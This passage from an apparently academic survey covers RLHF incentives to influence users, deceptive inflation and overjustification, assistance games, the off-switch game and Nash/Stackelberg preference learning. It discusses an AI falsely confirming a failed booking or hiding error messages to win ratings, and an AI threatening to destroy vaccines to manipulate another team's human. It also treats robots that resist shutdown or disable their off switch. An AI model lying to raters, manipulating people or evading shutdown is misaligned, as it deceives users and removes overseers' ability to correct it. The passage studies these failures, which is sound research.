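Researchers have disagreed about whether shorter horizons make influence less likely. Bob's case suggests that they do, since with only two steps the AI has no time to make up the reward it loses by converting him. Some kinds of influence also take many steps, so an agent trained on short episodes never discovers them.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this point for DR-MDPs with two reward functions, no randomness and no way to reverse the AI's influence on the person. If the average real-time reward per step after influence is higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough, because the extra reward eventually outweighs any one-off loss of reward from influencing them.

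Clickbait earns more reward today but leaves users disillusioned, so they give less reward later. An agent that looks only one step ahead will show it anyway, while an agent with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a system that plans further ahead might also learn to addict users.

The incentive to influence the person can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's constructions, leaving the person alone earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps and 9 in the third, then falls by 1 each step as its effect wears off. Influence is suboptimal for horizons up to 5, optimal from 6 to 15, and suboptimal from 16 on. A developer who tested only horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive to influence the person.

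It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. A recommender that picks each video to maximise the length of the whole session is formally myopic, but session length depends on everything that happens after the user clicks. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeatedly deploying the system and retraining it on such a measure could produce the same result as long-range planning.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

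Bob's preferences change. In the booking example the user's preferences stay the same, and only their beliefs are wrong. Lang and colleagues give exact definitions for that case. Let $G$ be the true total reward of a sequence of events, and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the total the evaluator expects after seeing their part of it. The evaluator's errors are

$$E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}}),$$

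for overestimation and underestimation. Write $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ for their averages under a policy, $J(\pi)$ for the average of $G$, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ for the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. Standard RLHF maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. Two kinds of failure follow, both measured against the truly optimal policy $\pi^*$:

- *Deceptive inflation*: $\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi^*)$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$. The policy looks better because people overestimate it more.
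- *Overjustification*: $\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi^*)$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi^*)$. The policy corrects people's underestimates, at a cost to the task.

Scott Emmons, a co-author, explained the difference between deceptive inflation and overjustification to Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, using the example of a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. It is deceptive inflation if he sweeps dirt under the couch, and overjustification if he carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see it while they are trying to watch television.

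The false booking message meets the first definition. Users rate the honest report at its true worth. The lie, which they rate 5 although it is worth −10, raises $\bar E^+$ from 0 to 15 and $J_{\text{obs}}$ from 2 to 5. (The formal model lets observations depend only on the state of the world, so the message has to count as part of that state.)

The 5 might reflect the user's doubt about whether a message claiming success is true. Suppose a genuine booking is worth 6 to the user, and they believe the message with probability $b$. They will rate it $6b - 10(1-b) = 16b - 10$, which is 5 when $b = 15/16$. Training favours lying over honesty when this rating exceeds 2, which happens when $b$ is above 3/4. Lang and colleagues found a threshold of this kind in simulations of an agent that installs software and can hide its error messages. Training stopped favouring concealment at exactly the level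 of suspicion their theory predicted.

Suspicion makes the other failure, overjustification, more likely. When a booking succeeds for a user with $b = 0.8$, a plain confirmation earns only 2.8. If the chatbot pastes in the whole log, the user is certain of the booking but has to scroll through pages of text, so the result is worth 5 to them instead of 6. Training therefore favours the log. It also still favours lying to this user after a failed booking, because a false confirmation earns 2.8 and the truth earns 2.

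Lang and colleagues prove that, when the state fully determines what evaluators see, if RLHF prefers a suboptimal policy to the truly optimal one, that policy shows at least one of these two failures. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and evaluators whose beliefs do not adapt to the policy. An ideal reasoner who knew the policy exactly would rate it correctly on average without seeing anything, but no user is in that position.

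Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything or to know what people believe. Emmons told Filan that this was deliberate, since trial and error can select misleading behaviour without any such knowledge. Filan pointed out that, oddly, a policy could count as deceptive merely because the best possible policy would have told people more. Emmons and his co-authors had considered allowing other baselines, but decided that a badly chosen one could change the meaning too much.

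### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If developers knew what an evaluator thought had happened, they could apply the feedback to that event instead of the real one. A rating of 5 for a false claim to have made a booking would then count mostly in favour of making real bookings.

This helps, but the feedback may still be compatible with several reward functions. With $b = 15/16$, the rating tells the developer that

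$$\tfrac{15}{16}\,G(\text{booked}) + \tfrac{1}{16}\,G(\text{not booked}) = 5.$$

The true values of 6 and −10 satisfy this equation, but so do 5 and 5, which would make the lie harmless. Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" for the set of all changes to $G$ that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs. The ambiguity disappears here if some users check with the airline and rate a confirmed booking at 6, because the value of the false one must then be −10.

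The accuracy of the answer then depends on the estimate of $b$. A developer who estimated it at 0.9 would infer −4 instead of −10. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. The error in the rewards can still be many times larger than the error in the beliefs, as it is in this case.

They also tested the method on four variants of their software examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF found the optimal policy in none of them, and the version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of these three successes to luck, because the theory predicted an ambiguity there too.

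Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that human evaluators think in features, such as "the flight is booked" or "the assistant admitted an error", rather than in probabilities over every possible sequence of computer states. The true value of an event is $G = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega R_\omega$, where $\lambda_\omega$ is how strongly feature $\omega$ is present and $R_\omega$ is how much the person likes it. The person's feedback is the same sum, with $\lambda_\omega$ replaced by the strength they *believe* feature $\omega$ has. The feedback determines $G$ if the person's beliefs across all observations are varied enough to span the feature combinations that can occur.

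Nobody has a list of a person's features, so Lang and Forré require only a model that "covers" the person's own model, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the person's model allows. They make a preliminary proposal to build one from the internal representations of large AI models, and their work on it is theoretical.

### Misleading somebody else's user

So far the AI has influenced the person whose feedback trains it. When several AI systems work for different people, one system may gain by influencing another's principal, the person that system serves. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, describe a hypothetical game with two teams, each made up of a human and an AI that share a reward function only the human knows. There are two types of vaccine, and team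 $j$'s reward is

$$R_j = \theta_j N_1 + (1 - \theta_j) N_2,$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ count the vaccines of each type and $\theta_j$, between 0 and 1, is the human's preference for type one. The humans say which type they prefer. Each AI then makes either 90 of one type or 50 of each.

Suppose the first team prefers vaccine type one and the second prefers type two. The first team's AI does better if the second team's AI also makes type one, and it can cause this by changing what the second AI learns about its human. In Ward and colleagues' example, the first AI can threaten to destroy all the vaccines, and the second human's best reply is to give in and withhold honest feedback.

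Their remedy is a shared-value prior, an assumption built into the AI that all the humans want similar things, so that $|\theta_1 - \theta_2| < \varepsilon$. The second human's honest answer is then useful to the first team's AI. Making 50 of each type beats making 90 of one type only when $\theta$ lies between 4/9 and 5/9. If the humans name different types and their preferences differ by less than 1/18, both preferences must lie in that range. With preferences of 0.53 and 0.48, for instance, the first team gets 95.4 if threats induce both AIs to make type one, and 100 if both AIs listen and make the mixture.

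Ward (2022), in a longer informal post under the same title, also shows that if a manipulator can make people behave in any way it likes, and its choice does not depend on what they want, observers can learn nothing about those people's preferences from their behaviour. Even suspected manipulation makes this evidence unreliable, because an observer cannot tell which behaviour is genuine.

The prior is a weak safeguard. It may be false, and an AI that relies on it might interrogate people to extract information. Rohin Shah objected in a comment on the post that it is temporary at best, because once the AI has learned all it can about its own reward, it gains nothing more from listening and again has an incentive to manipulate people. Ward largely agreed and was not sure he endorsed the prior, though he thought an assumption that encourages cooperation was the right type of solution. Neither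 text reports a trained system, so the game shows only that the incentive can exist.

### Is influence just a badly designed reward?

A sceptic could say that none of this needs a new kind of model, because the designer can add $\theta$ to the state and write a single reward function $R(s, \theta, a)$ that penalises turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. On this view, if the AI still does so, the designer wrote the wrong reward function.

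The mathematical part of this objection is correct. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen how to score whole histories, an ordinary MDP exists with the same optimal policies. The proof adds the full history to the state and gives the score as a reward at the end. But the designer still has to choose the score, and adding $\theta$ to the state does not determine which preferences should count. The most obvious choice, scoring step $t$ by $\theta_t$, is the real-time objective, under which the agent converts Bob.

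Converting Bob may be right if he really will enjoy it that much, but Carroll and colleagues respond with a case in which both versions of a person agree that they don't want to be influenced. In one state the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and in the other they score them at 25 and 20, so both versions prefer inaction by 5 points. Over two steps from the first state, inaction earns 5 + 5 = 10, but influencing the person and then leaving them alone earns 0 + 25 = 25. The real-time objective therefore favours influence that neither version wants, because it gives more weight to a higher score from one version than to a lower score from the other.

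The sceptic might instead object to the reward values, arguing that if natural Bob dreaded conversion, his −100 should become more negative the longer the life he would lose. But influenced Bob could raise his own values in response, and the model has no rule for who should stop first.

In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she resents now but will be glad of once she has energy. Her rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's, yet many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. A rule based only on rewards and transitions cannot treat them differently. Carroll and colleagues concede that a more detailed description might distinguish the two cases, but choosing which facts to add requires the moral judgement that the formula was meant to replace.

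The objection is much stronger for the booking. A user who learns what happened will take back the 5, and there is little doubt that the later opinion should count. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief should generally not count as a change of reward function, and they mention scoring events by what the person would say if their beliefs were correct. For deceived users, then, it is fair to say that the reward was badly designed, though fixing it is hard. Bob's case is different because he can know every fact about how the AI changed him and still prefer the result.

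## The human as a partner whose goal the agent must infer

A rating of 5 for a false booking message does harm only because training maximises ratings. In an assistance game, the AI system's reward is how well things go for the user, and a rating is only evidence of what the user wants. The system isn't given this reward function, so it has to infer the goal from what the user says and does.

### One reward that only the human knows

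Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game as a Markov game between a human $H$ and a robot $R$, or assistant. At each step both receive the same reward,

$$R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R;\, \theta),$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the human's goal, which stays the same throughout. At the start, chance draws $\theta$ from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the result. Both then see the state and each other's actions.

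The assistant updates its belief about the goal by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid a^H) \propto P(a^H \mid \theta)\, P(\theta).$$

The human model, $P(a^H \mid \theta)$, predicts what a person with goal $\theta$ would do. A thumbs-up changes the assistant's belief about $\theta$ but adds nothing to its reward, so the assistant gains nothing by tricking someone into giving one.

The approach grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in giving the inferred function to a robot. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but a robot given that person's reward function would try to get coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, which excludes behaviour meant to teach the robot.

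### What a question is worth

Suppose a user has one of two goals, and the assistant considers them equally likely. The right act earns a reward of 10, the wrong one earns −10, and asking the user reduces the reward by 1. Acting at once earns 0 on average, while asking and then acting on a truthful answer earns 9. If the assistant instead gives one goal a probability of $p$, acting on that goal without asking earns $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$ on average, which exceeds 9 only when $p$ is above 0.95.

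A system that learns a reward function first and optimises it afterwards would not ask a question. If it averages the two possible reward functions, either act is worth 0 and a question is worth −1. Averaging does harm when a person's behaviour can reveal the goal, though Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, point out that it is harmless in an ordinary MDP, where the agent can learn nothing more about its reward.

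*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes RLHF for chatbots because raters usually judge one response at a time. This discourages clarifying questions, whose benefit comes later in the conversation.

### Why the human gains by teaching

Because the reward is shared, the human can gain by choosing actions that show the robot her goal, even if those actions earn less reward immediately. In an example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person wants paperclips, worth $\theta$ each, and staples, worth $1-\theta$ each. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each, the same choice as in the vaccine game.

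With $\theta = 0.49$, she slightly prefers staples. Making two staples earns 1.02, but the robot then makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she earns only 1.00, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. In general, two staples followed by 90 more are worth $92(1-\theta)$, while the even split is worth 51. She should therefore make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. If she ignored the robot, she would make one of each only at $\theta = 0.5$.

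A robot can learn more from demonstrations designed to inform it than from expert behaviour, even when it expects expert behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn goals, and the robot chose better policies after the informative demonstrations. An algorithm played the human, so the experiment shows what people could gain by teaching this way but doesn't test how they actually teach.

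### The cost of finding good policies

Cooperative games with private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player must consider everything the other may have seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that assistance games are easier, since the goal is the only private information. They reduce the game to a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a single-agent problem in which part of the state is hidden. The assistant then only needs to track the current state and its belief about $\theta$.

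Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation needed by another exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the human is rational. But researchers could still solve only small problems, with fewer than 20 possible goals.

The reduction also assumes that someone can program both players with matching policies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is infeasible with people and leave open how two independent players would arrive at such policies.

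### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues tried a much larger problem, in which an assistant helps a human build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the human sees the blueprint. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid with ten block types, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Both players receive a reward of 1 each time either of them places or breaks a block correctly, and −1 each time either does so incorrectly.

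The researchers fixed a model of the human and looked for the assistant's best response to it. An assistant trained with PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly. It learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses about the human's goal were mostly wrong and because the shared reward depended partly on the human's actions, which made it a noisy measure of how useful the assistant's own actions were.

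Their own algorithm separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves. The search has to know the reward and the next state, but here both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network that reads the history of play and produces four outputs:

- which assistant actions look promising;
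- how much reward to expect from here on;
- how likely each block type is at each position in the finished house;
- what the human will probably do next.

In each simulated step, the program tries an assistant action, samples a human action and averages the reward over the houses it considers possible. Training moves the network's suggested actions towards those the search favoured, and corrects its predictions of the blueprint and the human's actions using the real ones.

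With a simulated builder and houses that were not in the training data, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best PPO version was rewarded only for its own actions and got extra training to place correct blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it may earn more reward by stopping the human from acting.

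They also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained much as language models usually are. One predicted a builder's next move, like autocomplete for code, and the other then learned to imitate a human expert assistant. With a more realistic simulated builder, who needed 245 actions without help, these two saved about five actions and AssistanceZero saved about 65. They did not include a full RLHF baseline, because it is hard to judge whether a single action, such as a step to the left, was helpful. The experiment therefore does not establish that assistance games beat RLHF.

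In the study with people, 16 participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player, in varying orders. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

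This is good evidence that the method can handle a huge number of goals, but the task suits it unusually well. Participants had an exact blueprint, which someone asking a chatbot for career advice does not, and the software could compute the true reward during training. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots with written task descriptions as goals, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the task was done. The judge's mistakes would then matter as much as a rater's do now.

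### When both players learn

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study players who have to learn to understand each other over $T$ rounds. In each round, the human sees the current goal and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Their measure of failure, assistance regret, is

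$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^T r_t(\pi_H, \pi_A) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^T r_t\big(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}\big).$$

The first sum is what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of that sum the players aim for. Even with ten goals and ten actions per player, there are $10^{20}$ pairs of policies.

Their efficient algorithms achieve $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, about 63%, with regret that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. Because this is slower than $T$, the average reward per round eventually reaches at least 63% of the best pair's. If the players agree beforehand on how sequences of human actions map to assistant policies, the regret grows only as roughly $\sqrt{T}$. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

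But the guarantee requires that the human, like the assistant, follow a learning algorithm, and that the assistant see the true reward after every round, whereas a chatbot sees at most a rating. The goals may change between rounds but must not depend on earlier play, so the guarantee doesn't cover people whose preferences the AI changes.

### Learning the goal from one move

In some games, a single action reveals the goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The goal is one of two shapes. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

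Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 0.2, and the person, who wants A, places a block at the side. A literal robot assumes that people act as if they were alone. Someone who wanted A would always choose the side, and someone who wanted B would choose it half the time, so the robot's belief in A rises to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The robot still assigns B a higher probability and completes B. If the person puts the block on top instead, the robot assigns B probability 1 and also completes B, so she cannot get shape A whatever she does.

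A pragmatic robot assumes pedagogic behaviour, meaning that the person chooses actions to inform it. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top, since that removes all doubt, so the robot infers A from a block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies when each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. The calculation is fast, but it has to go through every goal, which would be infeasible for $10^{400}$ houses. They tested the method only in simulations of the block example.

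### Known goals and unfamiliar partners

People and AI systems can coordinate badly even when both know the reward. In the video game Overcooked, cooks share a kitchen and earn points for finished dishes. Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and colleagues built a simplified version in 2019 to test agents trained by self-play, meaning with copies of themselves. These agents did very well together but much worse with a model of human play, because they relied on conventions that their new partner did not share. Agents trained with a model that imitated people did better. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, with real people.

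Collecting human play is expensive, so in 2021 DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play, a training method that doesn't need it. The method trains a varied group of agents by self-play and keeps copies from earlier in their training, when they were less skilled. A new agent then learns to work with all of them. In the cooking game Overcooked, this agent scored higher with human partners than agents trained by self-play or with a model that imitates human players, and people preferred it. In 2025 Kunal Jha and colleagues varied the kitchens during training instead of the partners and also reported better cooperation with people.

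*M³HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paused training in Overcooked up to five times so that people could comment on videos of the agents. A language model turned remarks such as "the red chef should get the onion" into extra rewards. The comments helped the agents improve, but the agents were cooking with each other, not with people.

The Minecraft experiments also show how much the choice of training partner matters. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human player. Those trained only to maximise reward completed about 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people, and assistants trained with these models did worst. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which completed 44%.

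It may be wrong to assume that the human and the agent share a reward. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue that a learner wants to perform well now, while a coach should want the learner to do well later without help. They gave the learner and the coach different rewards and tested the resulting coach with 33 people learning to race simulated drones. After 40 minutes of training, its pupils' lap times had fallen by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other AI coaches. A shared goal could include later independence, but the model of the human would then have to allow for learners who act against that goal by accepting too much help.

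### The off switch

The off-switch game is a small assistance game about whether a robot will let the human turn it off. The robot can act at once, which is worth an unknown amount $U$ to the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game in which chance draws $U$ and only the human learns it.

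Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's incentive to wait as

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^H(U)\,U\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\},$$

where $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the human allows the action. A rational human allows it exactly when $U$ is at least 0. They prove that $\Delta$ is then never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks $U$ could have either sign. If $U$ is 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 otherwise, acting is worth 6 and waiting is worth 8, because the human blocks the bad cases.

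The result depends on treating the human as a player. If the robot treated the off switch as part of the environment, pressed at random with a fixed probability, it would learn nothing about $U$ from a press, so waiting would never be better than its best alternative.

But people make mistakes. In the same example, let $p$ be the robot's probability that the action is good and $e$ the probability that the human makes the wrong choice. Waiting is worth $10p - 10e$ and acting is worth $20p - 10$, so when $p$ is at least one half, the robot should wait only if $e < 1 - p$, meaning that the human is less likely to choose wrongly than the robot thinks the action is to be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence and give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

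### Confident mistakes about people

The main objection to assistance games is that the robot may be wrong about the human and have no way of noticing. If it is mistakenly 99% sure that its action is good, it will override anyone it expects to be wrong more than 1% of the time. Ryan Carey similarly argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that the robot may have no incentive to obey a shutdown command if a programming error excludes the true reward function from those the robot considers possible. It will attribute the command to some other goal or to human error.

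Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in simulations that making the robot less certain strengthens its incentive to wait, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also note that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. They advise representing the robot's uncertainty accurately, which is hard to do when nobody has thought of the error.

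Another reply is to learn the human model from data. Laidlaw and colleagues had some success with this, using recordings of only five people. But building houses from a blueprint is a narrow task, and a model that predicts builders well is little help in predicting how people behave when they are misled or have not decided what they want.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot is easier to control even if its human model is wrong, because it responds more strongly to what people do. In their example, this helps only people who use the signals as the robot expects. With the same initial belief of 0.2 in shape A, and goals that really do occur at that rate, the robots build the right shape this often:

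| | Person acts to inform the robot | Person acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal robot** | 80% | 80% |
| **Pragmatic robot** | 100% | 60% |

The pragmatic robot fails when someone who wants B happens to put the block at the side. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proved in 2019 that literal interpretation is generally more robust when the robot may be wrong about whether people are teaching. People could learn a robot's signals by working with it every day, but a first-time user could not be expected to know them.

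### The booking as evidence about the goal

In the failed booking example, an assistant playing this game would report the error. It can read the tool's log, so it knows that the honest message is worth 2 to the user and the false one is worth −10, whatever rating each one gets. If it were unsure whether the user wanted a later flight or a refund, it could ask them.

A wrong human model can still lead the assistant to lie. Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether the user minds false messages. It thinks there is a 99% chance that the user does, which would make a false message worth −10, and a 1% chance that the user doesn't, which would make it worth 5. If it also wrongly assumes that users read the log, it may expect 1% of users who mind and 90% of those who don't to give a false message a rating of 5. After one such rating, the probability that this user doesn't mind rises from 1% to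 48%. After two, it is 99%, and lying appears to be worth about 4.8, more than the honest report. If the assistant knew that the user had seen only the message, it would expect the same rating from both kinds of user, and the probability would stay at 1%.

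## Preferences as the payoff of a game, without a reward function

RLHF and assistance games both assume that people's choices reflect a reward function. Such a function scores all responses to a prompt on one scale, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If people choose C over A, their preferences are intransitive, and no set of scores can reproduce them. Some researchers therefore drop the reward function and train directly on the comparisons, looking for a policy that no other policy beats.

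### Three responses in a circle

Suppose people compare three responses to the same prompt. Each row shows how often that response wins, counting a comparison with itself as an even split:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| **B** | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| **C** | 60% | 40% | 50% |

If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives A a reward of 0.42, C a reward of 0 and B a reward of −0.42. It predicts that A beats C and C beats B, each 60% of the time. People chose the opposite in both cases. Maximising this reward pushes the policy towards A, even though people prefer C to A.

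The ranking also depends on which pairs people compare. If the data contain no comparisons of A with B, the fit puts B first because B beats C and C beats A, even though people would choose A over B nine times out of ten. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, show with a similar circle that leaving out different pairs can put any of the three responses first.

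### A policy that no rival beats

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2023, Nash learning from human feedback. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

The two payoffs add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum apart from a constant, and the minimax theorem applies. Some policy therefore wins at least half the time against every rival.

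In the example, this policy plays A and B with probability 1/6 each and C with probability 2/3. Against it, A wins

$$\tfrac16 \times 0.5 + \tfrac16 \times 0.9 + \tfrac23 \times 0.4 = 0.5,$$

and the same sum for B or C also comes to 0.5. Each response's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, so C's large share comes from A's lopsided win over B. The duality gap measures how far a policy is from this equilibrium. It is the best rival's win rate against the policy minus the policy's own win rate against that rival. The gap is 0.2 for always playing A, 0.8 for always playing B, and 0 for the mixture.

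The full method adds a KL penalty for each player:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \; P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second penalty has a plus sign because the rival is minimising. This game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy $\pi^*$. Given a fixed rival, each player faces the ordinary RLHF problem with a win rate as the reward, so the equilibrium satisfies

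$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi^*)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that plays the three responses equally often, $\pi^*$ plays A 39% of the time, B 13% and C 48%. The penalty removes the strict guarantee, since always playing C would beat $\pi^*$ in about 53% of comparisons.

A Nash policy protects against the worst rival but can do less well than other policies against other rivals. Against a rival that picks a response at random, always playing A wins 60% of the time, while the unregularised Nash policy wins only 50%. It also gives different answers to the same prompt, which Pásztor and colleagues consider a drawback where users need consistency.

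### Training a policy against itself

Since both players use the same policy at equilibrium, developers can train a single model against its own responses. In SPO, which Gokul Swamy and colleagues introduced in 2024, the policy generates several responses, and each response's reward is the share of the others it beats. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), also from 2024, estimates how often each response beats the current policy and trains the next policy to approximate

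$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

When the shares in the example are equal, A wins 60% of its comparisons, C 50% and B 40%. With $\eta = 2$, one step changes the shares to 40% for A, 33% for C and 27% for B. Because A is now more common, C wins 51% of its comparisons and its share starts to grow too. The policy can keep circling, and the standard guarantee covers the average of all the policies rather than the last one.

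In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that training against one opponent at a time encourages this kind of oscillation. In their method, MNPO, each of $n$ policies competes against the other $n-1$. In the idealised update, a policy starts from the geometric mean of its opponents' probabilities and raises the probability of responses with a high average win rate against them. In practice, the opponents are earlier versions of the model being trained, each assigned a weight.

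They trained a 9-billion-parameter language model for three rounds. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, it won 52.3% of comparisons, against 48.0% for the best two-player method they tested, 43.9% for SPPO and 45.0% for the model before training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another such benchmark, it beat the best two-player method by only about 1 point. A language model judged the comparisons on both benchmarks.

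The training feedback in this experiment came from a reward model that scores each response, and comparing scores cannot produce circular preferences. The results therefore don't show that the method can handle such preferences. The gains must have some other cause, perhaps the steadier training that comes from having several opponents. Wu and colleagues also gave different players different reward models, which improved results further on some benchmarks, but the game is then no longer constant-sum and the equilibrium guarantee no longer applies.

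### A second player who improves the first answer

In Stackelberg learning from human feedback, the players move in turn. The leader, $\pi$, answers the prompt, and the follower, $\omega$, sees the answer and tries to produce one that people prefer:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\omega} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \omega(\cdot \mid y)}\big[P(y \succ y')\big],$$

again with a KL penalty for each player. In Conitzer's game, the follower saw only the leader's lottery. Here it sees the response actually drawn, so the leader gains nothing by randomising and, without the penalties, can pick the response whose worst defeat is mildest. In the example, that is A or C, each of which loses 60–40 at worst. The follower answers A with C, and C with B.

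Pásztor and colleagues designed the game for models that are trained on the pooled preferences of many people but used by individuals who have their own tastes and can ask for another answer. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, and the Nash policy plays all three equally often. A user who likes A best has a 70% chance of seeing it within three independent draws. If a follower instead always chooses the response that beats the previous one, three draws are certain to include A.

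This advantage comes from moving around the circle, and a single revision may lower the average win rate. In the earlier example, the follower replaces C with B, which has the lowest average win rate of the three.

In their main experiment, Pásztor and colleagues trained a small language model to play both roles. The follower's prompt contained the leader's answer and an instruction to improve it. The leader's answers beat the original model's 73% of the time and tied with those of a Nash-trained model. The follower's answers beat the original model's 80% of the time, the Nash-trained model's 59% and the leader's 60%. The follower also improved answers from models it had not trained with. But the same preference model was used for training and for scoring these comparisons, so the results show that the method optimises its objective well, not that people would prefer its answers.

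Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) provide a partial check in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*. They trained Stackelberg and Nash policies on another small model and had a separate language model judge the answers to 500 new prompts. The Stackelberg leader won 55% of the time.

Pásztor and colleagues also trained a larger model with 8 billion parameters. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares answers, rose from 9% to 35% for the leader's answers and 45% for the follower's revisions. But the revisions did worse on a test of explicit instructions that software can check, such as a word limit, following 62% of prompts compared with the leader's 72%.

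### How often preferences run in circles

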